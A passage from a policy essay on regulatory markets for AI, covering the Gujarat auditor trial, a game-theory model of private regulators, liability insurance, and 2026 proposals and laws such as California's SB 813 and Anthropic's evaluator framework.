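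Clark and Hadfield again reply that a lenient regulator would lose its licence. That depends on government carrying out the threat, and the precedents suggest it seldom does so in full. The SEC suspended a small agency and one line of S&P's business, the FAA took back part of Boeing's authority, and the Legal Services Board began enforcement proceedings only after a disaster. The dominant bodies in these cases, like FINRA, had no ready substitutes, and a market for regulating the most advanced AI might also have few.

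*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial that provides direct evidence on the question. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat on an audit system that a court had set up in 1996. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire a certified auditor every year to measure their emissions. The written safeguards were strict. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

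The trial covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers picked about half of them at random and, for two years, randomly assigned each one an auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a flat fee, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, and in the second year the auditors whose figures best matched these checks earned more. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

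Where plants chose their auditors, the auditors reported 7 per cent of readings for airborne particles as over the legal limit, but repeat measurements showed that the true figure was 59 per cent. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors. Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reductions were concentrated among the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties.

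Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the trial does not show how much of the effect came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plants. They argue that the parts depend on each other, and that repeat measurements, for instance, would do little if a reputation for leniency still helped an auditor get hired. India has since adopted one part nationally. Its Environment Audit Rules came into force on 29 August 2025, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*, and Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that they provide for the random assignment of auditors.

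The Gujarat result supports Clark and Hadfield's view that checks on results can keep private inspectors honest, since unannounced checks were central to the reform. But it also shows that the power to remove a licence is not enough by itself. The reform also took away clients' freedom to choose their inspector, and in Clark and Hadfield's design that freedom is what makes private regulators compete. Government could preserve some competition by assigning more clients to the regulators with the best results, but only where it can check those results as readily as engineers can remeasure a chimney's smoke.

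AI evaluators already face a mild version of the conflict. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists complains that AI safety claims still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories say that evaluators working inside AI companies should accept no payment that depends on their findings. This rule is sensible, but evaluators can still hope for more work. Bak-Coleman makes this criticism of the forum's separate independence standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). He says the standard cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage and does not cover pending job offers. Evaluators can also depend on AI companies to cover their costs. In *California is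 deciding who may verify AI* (2026), Stan reports that METR investigated a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face using credits that OpenAI had paid for.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund to break the link. Leading AI companies might each contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. A non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors, and assessors would rotate between companies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also want rules against shopping for a favourable auditor, and call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. They also propose a body that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. A common fund would fit a regulatory market fairly well, since private regulators could still compete for its contracts.

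Weil's alternative is mandatory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to pay from its own capital when something goes wrong. It may also gain more from safety than its client does. A post published by LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the example of fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours' houses. The homeowner has little reason to pay for that protection, but a company that insures the whole street gets much of the benefit.

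Insurers may be unable to judge AI risks or unwilling to cover them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the safety controls those customers describe exist. Insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never built the means to verify their customers' security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, citing the Financial Times, names AIG, Great American and WR Berkley among the insurers that have asked officials for permission to limit their liability for AI's mistakes. A law could require cover, but an insurer still cannot lose more than its policy limit or its capital, so it has less incentive to prevent the very largest disasters. Insurers also care only about harm that a court would make their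 clients pay for.

Insurers need someone to inspect AI systems, and a licensed private regulator could do it. If the insurer chose and paid that regulator, the regulator would be working for a company that loses money when an inspection is too lenient.

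## How the design was modelled, revised and partly enacted, 2020 to 2026

Clark and Hadfield described their market through examples but did not model how its participants would behave. Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled this behaviour in *Both Eyes Open* (2023) using evolutionary game theory, which assumes that players mostly copy strategies that earn more and occasionally try another at random.

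### A game between regulators and AI companies

The model has 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies. Each regulator chooses to be high quality or low quality. In the main example, a high-quality regulator pays for staff and tools that catch unsafe development 60 per cent of the time, while a low-quality one spends nothing and catches nothing. The companies race in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market, and they see what kind of regulator they have before deciding whether to develop it safely.

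A company that skips safety works 1.5 times as fast, but has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs it the prize. Two safe companies have an even chance of winning, so each can expect half the prize. If one of them skips safety, it gets there first, and its expected return, allowing for its speed, rises to 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. If both skip safety, each can expect only 0.3. Both companies are therefore tempted to be unsafe, although they would do better if neither were. (These figures leave out the cost of the safety measures, which is small in this example.)

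A high-quality regulator can remove the temptation to be unsafe by slowing any unsafe company it catches to half the speed of a safe one, which cuts the return from being unsafe against a safe rival to about 0.44. Companies will then be safe if their regulator is high quality and unsafe otherwise, so the outcome depends on whether regulators find it worthwhile to pay for quality.

Bova and colleagues compare two ways for government to reward regulators. A "bounty" pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but government takes the money back if it discovers unsafe conduct that the regulator missed. The table applies their formulas to a case in which quality costs 1 and the payment is 1.2.

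| How companies behave | Bounty: high-quality regulator earns | Bounty: low-quality regulator earns | Vigilant: high-quality regulator earns | Vigilant: low-quality regulator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

In the first row, which is the important one, a high-quality regulator deters its clients from misbehaving, so under a bounty it spends 1 and has nobody to catch. A low-quality regulator spends nothing and doesn't notice its clients misbehaving. Raising the bounty wouldn't help, because the high-quality regulator would still never collect it. Under vigilant payments, the high-quality regulator keeps its 1.2 and makes a profit of 0.2, while the low-quality one loses the payment. Any payment above 1 makes quality worthwhile in this case.

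In the long run, bounties left companies behaving as they would have with no regulatory market. Vigilant payments led many regulators, but not all, to invest in quality. The last row of the table helps to explain why some did not. Once companies have become safe out of habit, a low-quality regulator earns 1.2 and a high-quality one only 0.2, so regulators cut back on quality and unsafe conduct can return.

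Clark and Hadfield's design includes neither payment, since clients' fees fund the private regulators. But the licence resembles a vigilant payment, because a regulator keeps its income unless government finds that it has failed. The model therefore gives some support to the threat of revoking licences. Reputation may be a less reliable way to reward good regulators. Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system can become a hidden bounty if regulators earn high ratings by reporting violations, and that bounties may tempt regulators to exaggerate or invent violations.

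The result depends heavily on government finding what the regulators miss, and the payoffs are calculated as if it always does. If it finds unsafe conduct with probability *d*, a low-quality regulator keeps 1.2 × (1 − *d*) on average, while a high-quality one still earns 0.2. High quality is then more profitable only if *d* is above about 83 per cent. If government found half of the cases, the payment would have to exceed 2 to make high quality more profitable. Government might manage 83 per cent for car crashes, but to do so for hidden flaws in an advanced AI model, it would need inspectors about as good as the private ones. Bova and colleagues accept that government must be able to monitor AI companies independently, and they treat regulatory markets as a complement to government regulation.

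The model also matches companies with regulators instead of letting them choose, and it leaves out collusion. It therefore doesn't test the conflict of interest that the Gujarat trial exposed, although Bova and colleagues expect AI companies to pay more for a regulator they think will judge them favourably. They argue that a powerful company would find it hard to collude with most of the regulators in a thriving market, but this is a conjecture outside the model.

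Bova and colleagues also find that a regulatory market does better than direct government regulation when the risks are uncertain, but this result is weaker than it sounds. They give the government regulator the same detection rate as a good private one and assume that it never relaxes. When society would want companies to be safe, the government regulator deters all unsafe conduct and the market does not. It does worse overall because it also slows companies down when society would benefit from their taking risks, whereas private regulators stop investing once policing no longer pays. A real agency could decide to leave low-risk products alone.

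The comparison also depends on who suffers from a disaster. In the basic model, the only victim is the company that caused it. For large language models, Bova and colleagues guess, purely for illustration, at a 50 per cent risk of disaster and a fourfold gain in speed from skipping safety. They conclude that a regulatory market would mainly overregulate. When they add large harms to outsiders, the market looks much better and excessive regulation matters less. Those harms should also strengthen the case for a strict public regulator.

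### The 2026 restatement

Hadfield and Clark posted a revised version of their proposal in 2023 and published it in the law journal *Jurimetrics* in 2026. By then Clark was at Anthropic, the AI company he had co-founded, and Hadfield was at Johns Hopkins University. The three-party design is almost unchanged, but they now present it as the answer to a technical deficit and a democratic deficit in existing regulation.

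The technical deficit is a lack of detail about what an AI system must do. Hadfield and Clark contrast AI rules with Canada's rules for soft toys. A toy fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, ignites within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Nobody has written an equivalent test for a "fair" AI system, and the statistical measures of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once. Governments expect standards bodies to fill the gap, but the main international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, leaves the technical detail to each business, which sets its own objectives, assesses its own impacts and documents what it does.

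The democratic deficit arises when private bodies make political choices on the public's behalf. Engineers could safely write standards for steam boilers in the nineteenth century because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode on riverboats. People disagree about what counts as discrimination, a question democracies normally settle through legislation and courts. The public also can't easily follow the standards bodies' decisions. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the 14 AI standards that ISO had produced by summer 2022, under a licence that forbade them to share the documents.

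This argument is stronger than the 2019 paper's complaint about accountability, but it also creates a problem for regulatory markets. If government requires only that hiring software not discriminate unjustifiably, each private regulator has to choose between conflicting measures of fairness. A company then makes the political choice that a standards committee would otherwise have made. Government can make that choice itself by specifying the measure, but it then needs the technical knowledge it was thought to lack.

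The example of seven facial-recognition regulators suggests another solution, in which each country makes its political choice by accepting or rejecting methods, such as jury-like panels or audits of training data. Hadfield and Clark think this could work even between the United States and China, which would not have to agree on standards. They admit that companies might press a country to license a regulator it distrusts. Accepting or rejecting methods is also quite different from the original idea, in which government judged results and left the methods to the market.

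Hadfield and Clark reduce the drone prototype to a short example about facial recognition and instead describe a market for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The aim is to reduce the risk that someone uses a frontier model (one of the most advanced AI models) to make biological weapons.

Government would first announce when it expected to license testing companies, and a date by which every developer of frontier models, including those who release their models for anyone to download, must have a paid contract with one. A group of experts would then assess the applicants. A company would be licensed only if its testing justified high confidence that even state-of-the-art attacks on a model could not help terrorists and other non-state groups produce listed toxins. The experts would decide what "high confidence" meant, issue early guidance and re-examine the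 licensed companies fairly often. Over time they would add more detailed requirements or numerical measures.

This is more urgent than protecting delivery drones, and AI companies already pay outside testers for similar work. But it is a harder case for a regulatory market, because few companies build frontier models and government has to judge regulators by experts' opinions of the testing rather than by the number of bioweapon attacks. The experts could still do useful work, but the system they ran would be closer to professional licensing than to a market that holds regulators to account for results.

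Hadfield and Clark now present the design as an addition to the available methods, no longer as a general solution. They say it is unsuitable in some circumstances and acknowledge that governments might find such a large change infeasible.

### California's SB 813

American legislators have taken up one part of the proposal, government approval of private assessors, whom they call independent verification organizations (IVOs). Fathom, a group that campaigns for IVOs, sponsored California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026.

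The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors gain and lose IVO status. Applicants must show their qualifications and describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider their technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Approved IVOs will report every year on their methods and on any changes in funding that affect their independence.

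The law does not require anyone to hire an IVO, and it sets no safety outcomes for AI systems. An assessed company may pay its IVO at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the findings. Like the AI Evaluator Forum's payment rule, this does not stop an IVO from hoping for more work from the company. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

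Earlier versions were closer to the 2019 design. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that an early draft had the state's Attorney General approve private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from those that fell short. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Certification would still have been optional, but developers would have had a strong reason to buy it and a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

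By June 2026 the bill no longer included this protection from lawsuits. At that stage it would have created a seven-member state commission to write two levels of standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The lower level would have covered compliance with state law, and the higher one would have required "demonstrable outcomes" in safety and reliability. The Omidyar Network, a supporter, described a system in which California set the outcomes and independent experts checked whether AI systems achieved them. This is close to Clark and Hadfield's proposal, except that companies could have chosen not to take part. The final law has neither the commission nor the two levels of standards.

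SB 813 creates approved sellers without obliging anyone to buy, so it doesn't provide the guaranteed customers that Clark and Hadfield expected to attract investors. It may still be useful groundwork for a future requirement to hire AI auditors. The committee counted several attempts to require independent AI audits in California, none of which had become law by July 2026. Business groups opposing a related bill objected that AI auditors had no settled standards or professional rules. If California now develops credible criteria for auditors, that objection will carry less weight.

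The criteria will be hard to write. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. California's agency will still have to judge applicants' methods, without results to compare.

### Connecticut, Illinois and Congress

Connecticut included a pilot in a broad AI and online safety law enacted in May 2026. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five organisations to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's bill summary (2026). An outside institute will evaluate the programme and recommend what to do next. According to BABL AI, the pilot begins on 1 July 2027. Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* reports that it will last four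 years and that companies can earn seals of approval. Fathom describes participation as voluntary.

A voluntary pilot can show whether Connecticut can tell good assessors from bad ones and what an assessment costs. It will reveal less about how reluctant companies behave, because the companies that volunteer will probably be those that expect to pass. The state could learn more by repeating some of the assessments itself, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

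Illinois took the opposite approach from California. Its legislature passed a bill that would require developers of large AI models to hire a third-party auditor every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The auditor would check whether the developer had complied with the bill, which includes writing and following its own safety framework. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which was awaiting the governor's signature when the California committee described it in July 2026. The requirement would create demand for audits, but a developer could make compliance easier by writing an undemanding framework.

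In June 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require large frontier developers to retain a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the IVOs, set rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest, and suspend or revoke the licences of those that broke the rules.

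| Feature | 2019 design | California's SB 813, as enacted | Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory purchase | Yes, for every company in a regulated field | No | Yes, for large frontier developers |
| Outcomes set by government | Yes, as metrics or principles | None | No general safety outcomes; IVOs check compliance with the act and the adequacy of the developer's own framework |
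| Licensing | Depends on achieving the outcomes | Approval based on expertise, methods and independence | Licence based on qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice |
| Competition | Several regulators in each field, with easy switching | Possible, but companies need not hire any IVO | Possible among licensed IVOs |
| Enforcement powers | Private regulators can impose requirements and collect fines | IVOs have none over companies | IVOs report findings; the federal centre refers cases to the Attorney General |
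| Who pays | The regulated company | The assessed company may pay, if the fee does not depend on the result | Presumably the developer that retains the IVO |

The federal draft is much closer to the 2019 design than SB 813 is, but its IVOs are auditors rather than regulators. They would not write rules for their clients or compete to find cheaper ways of reaching a public goal. They could compete on the price and quality of their audits, but a client that wants an easy audit has little reason to pay for a thorough one.

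### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic (2026) backed several parts of the design in a policy framework published in June. The framework would legally require the largest developers to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months. This would apply to companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Evaluators would see the company's unredacted risk reports, test its most capable models and publish their disagreements. Anthropic also suggests exploring a licensing system for evaluators.

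The framework differs from the 2019 design in how evaluators are chosen and paid. Anthropic warns that companies may shop for the most generous evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and, particularly in high-stakes cases, assign the best ones to developers at random. Government or a common industry fund could pay the evaluators. These proposals resemble the Gujarat reforms, and they would address the conflict of interest more directly than the threat of losing a licence does. Random assignment would also end competition for clients wherever it was used, although evaluators could still compete for good ratings.

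Anthropic's framework leaves enforcement to government. An agency, acting directly or through the courts, could fine a developer, stop it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic would also be subject to these rules, and the penalties make its support for mandatory evaluation more credible.

Anthropic also says that, ideally, a government agency would be able to do the evaluators' job and might eventually replace them. Hadfield and Clark are much less hopeful about public bodies.
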